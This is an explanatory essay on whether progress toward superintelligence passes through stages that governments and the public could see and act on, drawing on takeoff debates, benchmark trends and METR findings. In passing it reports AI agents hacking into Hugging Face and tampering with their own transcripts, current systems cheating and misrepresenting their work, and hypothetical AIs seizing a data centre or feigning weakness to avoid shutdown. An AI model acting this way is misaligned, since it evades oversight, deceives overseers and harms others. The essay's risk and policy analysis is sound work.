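# Whether the path from current AI to superintelligence has checkpoints that governments and the public could see and act on

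## What the question asks and what would count as a checkpoint

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Nobody has built it, and researchers who take the prospect seriously disagree about how AI would get there. Some expect AI to pass first through intermediate stages that governments and the public can see and respond to. Others expect the stages to pass too quickly for anyone to respond, to happen out of sight inside companies, or to be so small that no single one prompts action.

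The disagreement matters in practice because people often respond to calls for early action by saying that it makes sense to wait until the danger is closer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, pointed out in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that this reply commits them to waiting for some unspecified future event after which everyone will know it is time to act. That strategy may be sound, but it depends on such an event happening and on outsiders recognising it while they can still do something.

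### Frontier systems and what might follow them

The most capable current AI systems, called frontier systems, are large neural networks. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train them on huge quantities of text, then on problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming. With the right tools, such a system can work as an agent, writing code, running it, reading the result and trying again. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a review co-written by staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, reports that the best systems complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days. In 2023, the best systems could complete only tasks that take humans seconds. Today's best systems also sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their own work.

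The British mathematician I. J. Good reasoned in a 1965 paper that a machine far better than any person at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow (quoted in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*). He called this machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, a condition that Gizmodo includes but many quotations omit.

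Chan and colleagues give a definition that is closer to measurable: an intelligence explosion is an AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. They concentrate on explosions that run on software alone, because a company can put a better AI system to work on research almost at once, whereas better chips require years of manufacturing and construction. Superintelligence doesn't require an explosion, since progress at today's pace could eventually reach it, and an explosion could run into physical or computational limits before producing superintelligence.

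A common measure of AI progress is the time horizon, which METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled professionals on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then runs an AI agent on the same tasks, six times each. It fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time a human needs. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is defined the same way and is shorter. The most capable agents' 50% horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019, perhaps faster since 2024.

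The hours in a two-hour horizon measure how long a task takes a human, as a stand-in for difficulty, not how long the agent can work alone. The agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of a GPT-5 agent on tasks near its horizon, which solved about a third of them every time, failed about a third every time, and was inconsistent on the rest. The tasks are also tidier than most paid work, and the human comparison is closer to a new hire than to someone who knows the project.

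Internal deployment is a company's use of an AI system in its own work, before or without public release. Once a system is public, outside researchers can test it and customers run into its faults. Until then, only employees and testers the company invites know what it does. This matters because companies use unreleased systems to build the next ones. Chan and colleagues warn that AI systems could take over a substantial part of AI research with no outside visibility.

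### Five conditions

A checkpoint, then, is an intermediate stage of AI progress that outsiders can observe, understand and act on before the next dangerous stage arrives. "Outsiders" here covers governments, the public and anyone else without privileged access to an AI company. The definition breaks down into five conditions:

1. The stage occurs. AI development really does pass through it, and does not jump over it.
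2. Outsiders can observe it.
3. Outsiders can tell what it means, well enough to justify the cost of acting.
4. Lead time exceeds response time. Lead time is the time between the moment a stage is reached and the moment the danger it announces arrives. Response time is the time needed to detect the stage, agree on what it means, decide and act.
5. Some available action would help.

All five conditions have to hold, and strength in one does not make up for weakness in another. If a single training run took a system from modest ability to superintelligence, there would be no intermediate stage to monitor. If the stage occurs inside a company that keeps it secret, a government won't know to use its emergency powers, however strong they are. If a government receives the data but can't interpret it, it has no grounds for a decision with serious drawbacks. If it interprets the data correctly but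 needs two years to pass a law against a danger six months away, it knows about the danger in advance but can't pass the law in time.

The last condition is the easiest to overlook. *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrates it with the fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967. NASA's engineers understood their spacecraft well enough to trace the probable cause and change the design, and six of the seven later missions that set out to land on the moon did so. According to the supplement, AI companies respond to bad behaviour by retraining a system until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what caused it. This contrast is slightly overstated, because developers and outside groups now publish investigations of incidents. But recording what a system did falls short of explaining why it did it, and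 a warning is less useful to people who cannot find the cause, because they may be able to stop but cannot fix the problem.

A checkpoint must meet all five conditions, so modest doubts about each can make the whole unlikely. Someone who gives each condition an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it hold, should give the checkpoint about a 33% chance (0.8 to the fifth power). That figure is for one stage, and the path to superintelligence may have many. A sceptic therefore has to argue that every candidate fails, which is why sceptical arguments tend to be general ones about speed or secrecy. An optimist needs only one candidate to work, but can't treat their chances as independent, because the secrecy that hides one stage would probably hide the next.

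The usual complaints about checkpoints concern different conditions. "Too fast" means that lead time is shorter than response time, even if everyone sees the stage and understands it. "Too opaque" means that outsiders cannot observe the stage, however long it lasts. "Too gradual" means that outsiders have no reason to treat this level, and not the one before it, as the level that calls for action. The stage still occurs, because a smooth rise passes through every level, and outsiders may see the whole curve, so the problem is what the stage means to them. Gradual change also lengthens response time, because agreement takes longer when no step stands out, and if agreement never comes, no lead time is long enough.

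Secrecy and speed require different remedies. Disclosure laws would help outsiders learn that a stage has been reached, but would do little to give them more time to act. Faster institutions still couldn't respond to a stage that nobody outside the company knows about.

### Lead time against response time

The comparison of the two times can be put as an inequality:

lead time > detection + agreement + decision + action

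The time available to respond starts when a system reaches the stage, whether or not anybody has announced it, so it has to cover detection too. Each week of undisclosed internal deployment leaves outsiders one week less to act.

Using a simple model and central values for very uncertain quantities, Chan and colleagues estimate that full automation of AI research could raise the pace of progress tenfold in about a year and a half. At that pace, a stage that now comes a year before some danger would come about five weeks before it. METR says that one time-horizon evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks of calendar time, so a single measurement would use up between a fifth and two-fifths of the lead time before any debate about the result began. Chan and colleagues note that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years.

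Response time depends on who is responding and what powers they have. A company can stop its own training run in an afternoon, a regulator with standing powers might need weeks, and a treaty takes far longer, so the same stage can be a checkpoint for one of them and useless to another. Preparation shortens response time because people can agree and decide what to do before the stage arrives, which is why Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in. A first action that only slows development also adds to the lead time for a second. A pause can therefore be worth having even if it doesn't solve the problem, provided that somebody can impose it quickly and uses the time.

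How much a warning helps also depends on the kind of danger. The same amount of warning would give less protection against a biological threat than against a cyberattack. In computer security, attack and defence could both move at the speed of software. Chan and colleagues observe that AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine.

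### Fire alarms, warning shots and capability thresholds

Writers on AI risk use several neighbouring terms, sometimes interchangeably, and none of them means the same as a checkpoint.

A fire alarm, in Yudkowsky's metaphor, is a signal that makes it socially acceptable to treat advanced AI as urgent, whether or not any harm has occurred. He argued that an alarm in a building mainly lets people leave without looking foolish, and that it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door. AISafety.info's *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* gives the example of an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. That would have been a fire alarm for AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with human-level ability across the board) if people had widely agreed beforehand that general human-level reasoning would follow soon after. The release of ChatGPT was somewhat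 like a fire alarm, since public awareness rose and attention to AI safety then increased markedly.

A signal of this sort can influence public opinion without identifying a particular stage or leaving enough time to respond. Conversely, a regulator that received a confidential report and had the power to halt a project could act on a checkpoint before the public heard of it.

A warning shot is a harmful or nearly harmful event, short of catastrophe, that reveals a larger danger, though usage varies. The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, uses the term only for events that are themselves global catastrophes. AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?* describes a broad sense, which covers any AI-caused event that inspires concern, and a narrow one, which requires disastrous consequences. It gives the example of an AI system of human-level intelligence that tries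 to take over a data centre and is stopped before it does significant harm.

Much the same event appears in *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, a post that calls a warning shot convincing if it leads more than half of policymakers to want AI development stopped. A researcher told the post's author that an AI taking control of a data centre would change their mind, and the author commented that this would probably be too late. So a warning shot can be vivid and correctly understood but still fail as a checkpoint, because the evidence that persuades people arrives at the same time as the danger.

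A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that a company names in its safety policy, along with the precautions it promises to take when a system reaches that level. A typical example is the ability to give an untrained person real help in making a known biological weapon. The company chooses the threshold, runs the tests and judges the result, and it may later rewrite the policy. Outsiders gain a checkpoint only if the company tells them the result in time and they can act on it themselves. Chan and colleagues suggest stronger reporting and auditing duties for companies whose systems pass a threshold of ability at AI research. Policymakers would weigh where that threshold should lie, which would move part of the judgement out of the company.

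### Four hard cases

A record score on a benchmark, a standard test of ability, can be public and still fail as a checkpoint if nobody outside the field can tell what it means. Specialists may not do much better. METR marks time horizons above 16 hours as unreliable with its present set of tasks, so its measurements are least reliable for the strongest systems. A deeper problem is that people can misjudge what a test requires. Yudkowsky gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. People had thought that championship chess would require progress towards general intelligence, but they mostly learned that a machine can play chess well without it. The first impressive tasks that AI masters tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated, so a record partly shows that the test was easier than people thought. A benchmark score could still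 serve as a checkpoint if experts whom governments trust had agreed in advance what it would imply. If they debate this only after the score is announced, the debate adds to the time governments need to respond.

A company might find in private tests that its model has a dangerous capability, such as great skill at breaking into computer networks, and not disclose it. The stage has then occurred, and the company may fully understand it. It can serve as a checkpoint for the company, if staff delay the release and add safeguards, but not for anyone else. Outside testing only partly solves this, because METR's policy is to publish a time horizon once the model is public, and a model may do a good deal of work before then. Current mandatory reporting rules are also insufficient because, according to Chan and colleagues, they either cover internal use in AI research inadequately or do not specify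 which indicators companies must report. Whether a stage is a checkpoint therefore depends partly on institutions, since a better rule would let outsiders see the same discovery with no change in the technology.

An accident is harder to classify when everybody hears about it but the developer blames a misconfiguration. Suppose AI agents get out of a test environment and into another organisation's computers, and an engineer had indeed set up the environment wrongly. The mistake explains how the agents got access to outside machines, but not what they did with that access. If they showed no new ability and would have kept to their task behind any properly built barrier, the accident did not mark a new stage, and outsiders are right to dismiss it. If they keep looking for gaps after the repair, it did mark a new stage, and outsiders who dismissed it were wrong.

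Telling these apart requires records that the company holds, and those records may be unreliable. Chan and colleagues recount that the OpenAI agents that hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in 2026 also tried to tamper with their own transcripts. *If Anyone Builds It* expects convenient interpretations to prevail. It describes a hypothetical disaster in which a terrorist tricks an AI system into helping. Companies might then say that the system was too dumb to see through the trick and that the answer is a smarter one.

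The rise in the share of code that AI writes is the clearest case of "too gradual". Anthropic's figures, as Chan and colleagues give them, put AI's share of the company's approved code in the low single digits in January 2025 and at over 80% in May 2026. Sixteen months is not slow by the standards of most industries, but no single day in that period brought a change that a minister would have needed to hear about that day. Anthropic disclosed the figures voluntarily, and their meaning is uncertain because writing code is only one part of research. Anthropic estimated that in August 2026 AI completed a far smaller share of research and development work, 26%, with only high-level human supervision, though that was up from 1% about half a year earlier.

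A government could turn such a curve into a checkpoint by choosing a level in advance and deciding what happens when the curve reaches it. It would then have to defend its choice of level. Chan and colleagues want governments to detect the onset of an intelligence explosion, but they concede that defining one precisely is tricky and leave that to future work.

### The main positions

Yudkowsky thinks the signs will stay open to dispute until very near the end, so there will be no moment when everyone knows it is acceptable to act. If Anyone Builds It allows that warning shots may happen, but expects them to be unclear, to come from systems much weaker than superintelligence, and to help only people who have already prepared. Gradualists, the best known of whom is the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, expect weaker systems to cause visible trouble on a smaller scale well before stronger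 ones could cause a catastrophe. According to AISafety.info's summary, Grace (2021) replies to Yudkowsky that fire alarms are neither very common nor very important, and that people have many other ways to overcome the fear of looking foolish. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion is a serious possibility within years, and that governments could follow its approach if they obtained the data from companies and prepared their responses beforehand.

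These positions differ over separate conditions, which have a natural order. The first is whether progress passes through intermediate stages, since the other conditions matter only if it does. The second is how long the stages would last. That depends partly on reliability, meaning how consistently AI systems do what they are able to do, because people have to check the work of an unreliable AI researcher and checking takes time. The third is whether outsiders could see the stages, and the fourth is whether change in small steps gives anyone who sees it a reason to act. The events of 2026 are a first test of the answers, and they raise the practical question of whether governments can set up checkpoints in advance.

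## Whether progress passes through intermediate stages

People who call AI progress gradual may mean that no new system is far more capable than the one before it. They may instead mean that the products on sale improve without jumps, or that effects on society, such as faster economic growth, lost jobs or new kinds of attack, arrive without jumps. Writers often treat these claims as one, but any of them can be true while the others are false.

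A company could improve its systems a little every week but keep them for its own research and go on selling last year's version. Capability would then grow smoothly, but customers would see no change for a year and then a very large improvement. Conversely, a laboratory's sudden advance could change society slowly if hospitals and banks took ten years to trust it.

A checkpoint depends on AI capability passing through intermediate stages, because a stage that is skipped can't be detected. But few outsiders test frontier systems. Most use products and read economic statistics, so their warning depends on whether products and society also change in stages.

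### Continuous does not mean slow

In 2018 Christiano stated the gradualist view as a testable prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* quotes him as predicting "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. World output now doubles about every 25 years, growing slightly under 3% a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. His prediction became known as slow takeoff, but it is slow only compared with the alternative, in which the economy looks ordinary until AI transforms it within months.

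Progress can be continuous and still be very fast. Speed matters because the public sees AI progress at intervals, mostly when a company releases a system. If a company releases one every four months and progress is ten times as fast as it is today, each release brings 40 months of progress at today's pace. Customers would experience that as a jump, even though progress in the laboratory had been continuous.

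In its 2025 approach to AGI safety, Google DeepMind explicitly distinguishes gradual progress from slow progress. It assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general capability will not make large jumps as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. From this it argues that developers can find the flaws in their safety methods on slightly weaker systems first. It assumes no limit on progress per calendar month, because AI systems that do research could make research effort itself grow very fast. The continuity assumption could therefore hold all the way to superintelligence and still leave governments only a few months to act.

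### The case for intermediate stages

Christiano and Yudkowsky debated this question in a series of online conversations in 2021. Christiano argues that whatever people can build now, they could have built in a slightly worse form a little earlier, and that the worse form is usually still worth having. He also argues that useful technology takes a lot of work and that bigger rewards draw more people to do it, so a well-funded and crowded field leaves few easy improvements for one team to stumble on. If he is right on these points, AI that can transform the world will come after AI that is nearly as good and already valuable.

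Applied to an intelligence explosion, the argument implies that AI will be mediocre at improving AI before it is great at it. Mediocre AI would already speed up research somewhat, so the acceleration would start small and grow. Christiano pointed out that chess programs, ships and computers improved along fairly regular curves, and that even the Industrial Revolution appears in British output as a smooth exponential. He put the probability of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

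Yudkowsky's counterexamples are inventions that work only past a threshold. No slightly worse atomic bomb preceded the real one as a warning, and the Wright brothers' aeroplane was the first that could fly at all. Christiano replied that early aeroplanes had little value and became important only after a growing industry had made them much better. That reply fits his premises well, but the bomb is harder for him to explain because it was important the first time it worked.

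Christiano and Yudkowsky ended up debating human evolution. Neuron numbers roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans. The first increase changed little, while the second led to language, mathematics and nuclear weapons. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for science or technology, so easy improvements in those abilities went unmade until a small change produced them. He argued that AI companies do select for usefulness and would make such improvements along the way. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, compares evolution here to a company that forgets to have a sales department, then sells millions of units overnight when it founds one. Yudkowsky countered that humans weren't selected for nuclear engineering either, yet the mental abilities that evolved for chipping flint and outwitting rivals were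 general enough for it. A developer who reached that kind of generality might likewise gain many abilities at once.

Alexander ended up thinking that the chimpanzee analogy deserves little weight, which seems right, since it is a single case in which nobody was trying to produce the result. It still shows that intermediate stages can exist and be short. The stages between chimpanzees and humans, including *Homo erectus*, which probably had language but no mathematics, took about seven million of the 500 million years since complex animals appeared. The same share of the history of AI since 1955 is about one year, though Alexander calls this comparison very forced.

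Some of Yudkowsky's objections would apply even if Christiano were right that capability grows smoothly, because outsiders could still get little warning. Progress may look gradual only in retrospect, once people know which trend they should have been tracking. Alexander illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose effective IQ triples every year. When it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a minor paper about a benchmark, but when it goes from 66 to 200, it transforms society. Regulation could also keep moderately capable AI out of everyday life, so that self-driving cars, for instance, might still be awaiting approval when far more dangerous systems arrived. And an AI that expected people to switch it off if it looked too capable would have a reason to look weaker than it was.

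### A speed limit set by the outside world

A separate argument for gradual change comes from *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to spread through society as electricity and the internet did. Narayanan defended it in an exchange with Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published in April 2025 as *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* He argued that an AI system that books travel or drives a car has to operate in real conditions, fail and learn from the failures. The developer must wait for that experience to accumulate, and customers are reluctant to try systems that are still unreliable. Narayanan thinks this limits how fast AI can develop as well as how fast people adopt it, especially for tasks such as shopping, where a mistake can lose the user money, rather than summarizing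 research, where it wastes some of the reader's time.

He said it would count against his view if training on games, code and simulations carried over well to messy real tasks, because developers could then avoid the wait. Cotra thinks the companies are aiming for this, and that ten million practice runs on video games might cut the number of real-world examples a system needs to become a lawyer from ten million to ten thousand.

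Cotra then asked Narayanan why he expected progress to be continuous enough to give plenty of warning. Narayanan said he expects continuity by default, a forecast that is only as good as the evidence for the speed limit. He also said people can make progress continuous by structuring their research properly. They can measure dangerous abilities as these develop, and they can let weak models spread so that defences improve along with the threat. If no warning comes, he thinks the most likely reason will be that people did too little of the right kind of measurement. Continuity therefore depends partly on what people do, and they can't count on it if they neglect to measure.

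His remaining argument was that, without some continuous quantity to observe, a demand for costly precautions has the same structure as a demand to prepare for aliens who might land tomorrow without notice. This is a strong point about politics, because governments lose legitimacy when they impose heavy restrictions on speculative grounds. But it is not evidence about AI, since the difficulty of making policy for sudden change does not make sudden change less likely.

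In reply, Cotra worried that even without a jump in capability, companies would apply AI almost exclusively to further AI research. They would sell enough to keep investors interested but put off building products such as an excellent personal assistant, which would be much easier to make once the research was done. The effects on everyone else would then arrive late and close together. Narayanan thought this unlikely because he believed much of the learning has to happen through deployment, and because the companies had already put more effort into products than they had hoped to.

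Cotra pointed out that the two were also asking different questions. Narayanan was thinking of when AI will have taken over every kind of work, which has to wait for the most cautious adopters in fields such as medicine and law. Cotra was asking where the first explosive consequence might occur. That takes only one user, such as a criminal who doesn't wait for regulators to approve or customers to feel comfortable. Both could be right, in which case a government that tracked average adoption would see the slow adoption Narayanan predicts but learn nothing about the event that worries Cotra.

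Cotra pressed the point with a hypothetical trial in which AI successfully coaches random high-school students to make smallpox. Narayanan hoped earlier tests would have shown the danger approaching, and he preferred tighter controls on the materials needed. Cotra asked what should happen if nobody had run those tests. He granted that some form of pause could be warranted if the evidence were compelling and the pause would really keep the ability from attackers. Much of their disagreement therefore depends on whether anyone runs the intermediate tests.

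Cotra and Narayanan came closest to agreeing on what evidence could settle the question. Cotra asked what it would mean if detailed information from inside the companies showed AI systems rapidly gaining broad authority, acting at the level of team leaders and moving significant sums of money. Narayanan said this would substantially change his views. He also supported the transparency needed to get such information, as a way to make progress continuous.

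### What the two camps agreed on

*AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others that also appeared in April 2025, describes AI systems that automate AI research and reach superintelligence within a few years. That November, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) set out what the two teams agreed on. It defines strong AGI as AI that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and more cheaply. Both teams expect AI to behave like a normal technology until strong AGI exists. When AI automates one part of AI research, the remaining parts still limit the overall pace, so progress speeds up but not dramatically.

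The two teams also agree that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal. *AI 2027* predicts that progress will be continuous and will accelerate sharply once AI fully automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor expect shortages, such as the lack of real-world data, to hold progress back. Both teams therefore accept that there are intermediate stages, but they disagree about how much progress will speed up after AI research is fully automated.

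If both teams are right that AI will look like a normal technology until shortly before strong AGI, the economy will look normal too, and anyone who waits for unusual growth or mass unemployment will get little notice. But the *AI 2027* team says in a footnote that AI might stop being normal somewhat before the first strong AGI. Both teams also wrote that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic, and that governments should watch for it.

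Results from 2026 already cast doubt on some of the joint predictions. The group thought it possible that AI would match or beat human experts on nearly all the standard benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and on some of the hardest this happened in 2026. They also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. The mathematical results of October 2026 are evidence against that, if mathematics counts as science. Their prediction that AI might still fail to book a flight to Paris in 2029 remains open. The same system could prove theorems and fail to fill in a booking form, which is one reason a single picture of "how advanced AI is" misleads people.

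### Smooth trends and sudden scores

METR's time horizon has risen quickly and without an obvious break. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o1, the best model at the end of 2024, had a 50% horizon of 41 minutes, and that a year later the best system METR had tested reached 2 hours 53 minutes. By the end of December 2025, METR had put Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours 49 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. At an 80% success rate, the same model's horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as older models. METR then revised its set of tasks, and the forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts the new trend at about tenfold growth a year, against 3.3-fold on METR's original estimate. This faster growth does not mean that any stage was skipped.

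Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, combines scores from many tests into its Capabilities Index. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* shows the best score rising from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for o1 in December 2024. Epoch's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a score of 167 for that OpenAI model in September 2026. Growth sped up by about 90% after April 2024 and has since stayed near 15 points a year.

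The closest thing to a jump in these series is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced two months after Claude Opus 4.6. A forum post, *Over eight months of progress in two*, extrapolates from the model's gain on the capabilities index to almost three doublings of the time horizon, from about 12 hours to 87. METR measured a horizon of at least 16 hours, which is at the limit of what its tasks can measure, so it is unclear whether the horizon jumped or just kept climbing.

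Scores on single tests, by contrast, have risen sharply within 14 months or less. ARC-AGI-3 puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments without telling it the rules, and people can solve all of them. The best AI score at its release in March 2026 was 0.5%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation's later result pages give 30% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 63% for GPT-6 Astra in early September. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports a best score of about 5% at launch in July 2025 and 97.6% fourteen months later, although Epoch had corrected the problem set in between, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) relays that AI scores on a benchmark of freelance tasks that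 take people about ten hours rose from under 2% to about 40% in a year.

Steady growth in ability can produce scores like these. Suppose a test consists of problems of similar difficulty, and a system's chance of solving one depends on how far its ability *a* lies above or below that difficulty *d*:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d))

If ability starts four units below the difficulty of the test and rises by two units every quarter, the score is 2% at the start, 12% after three months, 50% after six, 88% after nine and 98% after a year. Ability grows by the same amount each quarter, but most of the rise in the score comes between months three and nine. The test barely registers progress before then, and afterwards the score has little room left to rise.

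Long tasks make the rise even steeper. If a task takes 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, a system that gets 95% of steps right will finish less than 1% of tasks. At 99% it finishes 37%, and at 99.9% it finishes 90%.

Epoch's index stays smooth partly because it combines many tests of different difficulty, so scores on one test begin to rise as another reaches its ceiling. But a system that leapt past several levels of difficulty would have raised scores on many tests together and pushed the index well off its trend, so the smoothness is also evidence that capability has grown continuously. It is weaker evidence about consequences, because nobody has established how many points correspond to the ability to, for example, take over a company's network.

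A score can also jump with no change in the model. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses (the software that connects a model to a test). Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used context-management features designed by OpenAI. Anyone who compared a rival's lower July score with Astra's higher September score would have mistaken a difference in software for a large gain in intelligence.

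A government would almost certainly notice sudden jumps in AI capabilities but miss gradual progress. Transformer observed at the end of 2025 that the year's largest gains came incrementally and were in coding agents, which most journalists and policymakers never use. Ordinary ChatGPT users hardly noticed the improvements, because earlier models already answered their questions well enough. By contrast, Christiano told an audience in Toronto that the surge of AI results in mathematics in October 2026 was, for many people, "an extremely alarming warning shot" (BetaKit, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, 2026).

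Yet the trend is more useful for planning than a jump on a test. By the time the score jumps, models already have the ability that the test measures, so the jump gives no lead time. An official who looked only at FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025 would have seen a score of 5% and might have concluded that the ability was a distant prospect. To expect the jump, the official would have needed to know the trend in general ability and have a fair estimate of how far above it the problems were.

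### How fast progress was moving in late 2026

Most public trends include only released models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also uses Anthropic's internal data, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Zvi quotes the main result in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on the company's own version of Epoch's index. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause and thought that AI assistance probably accounted for most of the speed-up by October 2026.

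Zvi, a blogger who follows AI closely, thinks the unreleased models on the chart rule out a milder reading, in which Mythos was a single step up and the rate of progress otherwise stayed the same. The released models alone would allow that reading. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* counts three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October. Including them raised the estimated speed-up only from about 1.7 to about 1.9, so they affect the shape of the curve more than its average slope.

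The finding may also be partly specific to Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's blog post *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR gets a factor of 1.4 when it includes models from all developers, and that METR thinks Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low. A factor of 1.4 would still be an acceleration, but a much less startling one.

This is the best evidence so far on the 2021 dispute, and it favours Christiano on one important premise: AI that is mediocre at improving AI has arrived before AI that is great at it. Anthropic's staff told METR that the speed-up came mainly from AI assisting people, not from AI working on its own. The evidence also partly supports Cotra, since some of the gain went into systems that outsiders could not buy. Even when a stage exists, people may not be able to tell when it began. METR's *Review of the "Risks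 from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The economic record is less clear. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, plots the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini. Revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in early 2026, although on a logarithmic chart it looks like a straight line, which would mean steady exponential growth. Todd attributes the acceleration to Anthropic, which had been growing much faster than OpenAI and was becoming a larger part of the total. By November the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel was asking Christiano why revenue growth was slowing if AI progress had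 doubled. Capability and its economic effects can apparently move in different directions for a time.

Christiano now expects much faster progress than the word "gradualist" suggests. He gave the Hinton Lectures, a series on AI safety, in Toronto in November 2026, two months after joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In an introduction to the published lectures, the interviewer Rob Wiblin summarized the forecast as much faster gains within a year or two, as AI automates AI research the way it has begun to automate mathematics. In the second lecture, Christiano said there was "really no evidence" that progress would slow in the next four years. He considered machine learning similar enough to mathematics to see a comparable surge, though it is messier and its experiments need more computing power. Infobae reports that he had raised his odds of sustained acceleration from 50% to about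 two-thirds in two months, based on data he called low-confidence.

A week later, in an interview for Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow down. He also said that his most obvious past mistake was to expect slower progress, a concession that Zvi quotes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026). These are one researcher's judgements, and he says that his estimates of risk are not based on a quantitative model.

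Christiano can still hold that progress is continuous despite this, but the warning sign he proposed in 2018, a four-year doubling of world output, might not appear. Output is not on course to double in four years. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and output then doubled within a year, no four-year doubling would have come first, and the takeoff would have been fast by his definition. Capability would still have passed through every stage, but the growth statistics that finance ministries watch would have shown almost none of them.

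Other forecasters put the odds lower without dismissing the possibility. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), published at the end of November, Kokotajlo estimated a more than 50% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. The researcher Ege Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, put the chance at about 20%. They agreed that their estimates were not far apart and that society needs a plan in either case.

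## How long each stage would last in an intelligence explosion

The stages of an intelligence explosion would get shorter as AI improved, because each advance would speed up the work on the next one.

The process is a loop. A company trains an AI system and uses it for AI research. The system writes code, runs experiments and finds ways to get the same performance from less computing power, or better performance from the same amount. The company uses these findings to build a successor that needs less computing power to run or is better at research. The same chips can then support more research, so the next findings come sooner.

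Loops like this are common in technology, since better chips have long helped engineers to design better chips. This one would differ because people would drop out of the research. While people do most of the work, better AI speeds up only the part that AI does. Once AI does all of it, doubling the AI labour doubles the whole workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, whereas frontier companies employ thousands. OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day, and a model uses roughly half a million on a task that takes a researcher one working day. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's systems.

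### A model of full automation

To work out how fast such a loop would run, Chan and colleagues borrow a formula from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is software quality, roughly how much a company gets out of a given amount of computing power, and E is research labour, the effective number of researchers. The left-hand side is the speed at which software quality rises. The exponent λ describes how much extra researchers speed up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress, and if λ is lower, researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how much harder new ideas become to find. With a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate of A falls by a factor of 2^β every time A doubles.

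After full automation, E rises in proportion to A, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Some improvements make AI researchers better without making them cheaper. For these, Chan and colleagues assume the same proportion, which they admit is questionable. Replacing E with a constant times A, and dividing both sides by A, gives the growth rate:

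(1/A) × dA/dt = c × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the exponent on the right is positive, so progress speeds up as software improves. If λ is smaller, progress slows down, and if the two are equal, software quality grows at a constant rate.

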